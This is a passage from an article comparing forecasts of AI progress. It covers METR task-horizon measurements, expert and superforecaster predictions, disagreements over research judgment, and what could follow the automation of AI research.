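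They also disagree about when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, which METR can measure within a year or two. The median expert expected this by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes, about 1.4 doublings short of eight hours. Even at METR's old rate of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach eight hours in about February 2027. So either the experts expected a severe slowdown, or they based their forecast on the horizon when the survey opened, which was about 1.5 hours. Panellists had also expected the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3 to 4 hours, and METR reported one in that range before the survey closed.

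The disagreement with Sayash Kapoor is partly about which developments matter. He expects most organisations to adopt AI slowly, and that could happen even if one company automated its own research in 2027. Mowshowitz likewise separates the date when an AI has certain abilities from the date when it affects the physical world.

The factual dispute is about work that software cannot score. Kapoor was not surprised when models did worse on METR's judgment tasks in November. If research depends mainly on such judgment, agents could become extremely good at programming experiments and still need people to decide which ones to run. Halstead, a member of the AI Futures Project, cites preliminary tests by P-Zero Research that point the other way. In those tests, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, but only on tasks whose results could be verified.

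The second factual question is what would happen after AI research was automated. In the AI Futures Project's model, automated researchers build systems that can do other intellectual work, often within a year or two. This could take much longer if the new systems needed data from hospitals, courts or factories that better algorithms cannot replace, or if experiments still needed more computing power than companies could get. Lifland named data shortages as a reason for caution in August, and the project's model already includes the limit on computing power. No company has fully automated its research yet, so the forecasters have no example of how long the next step takes.
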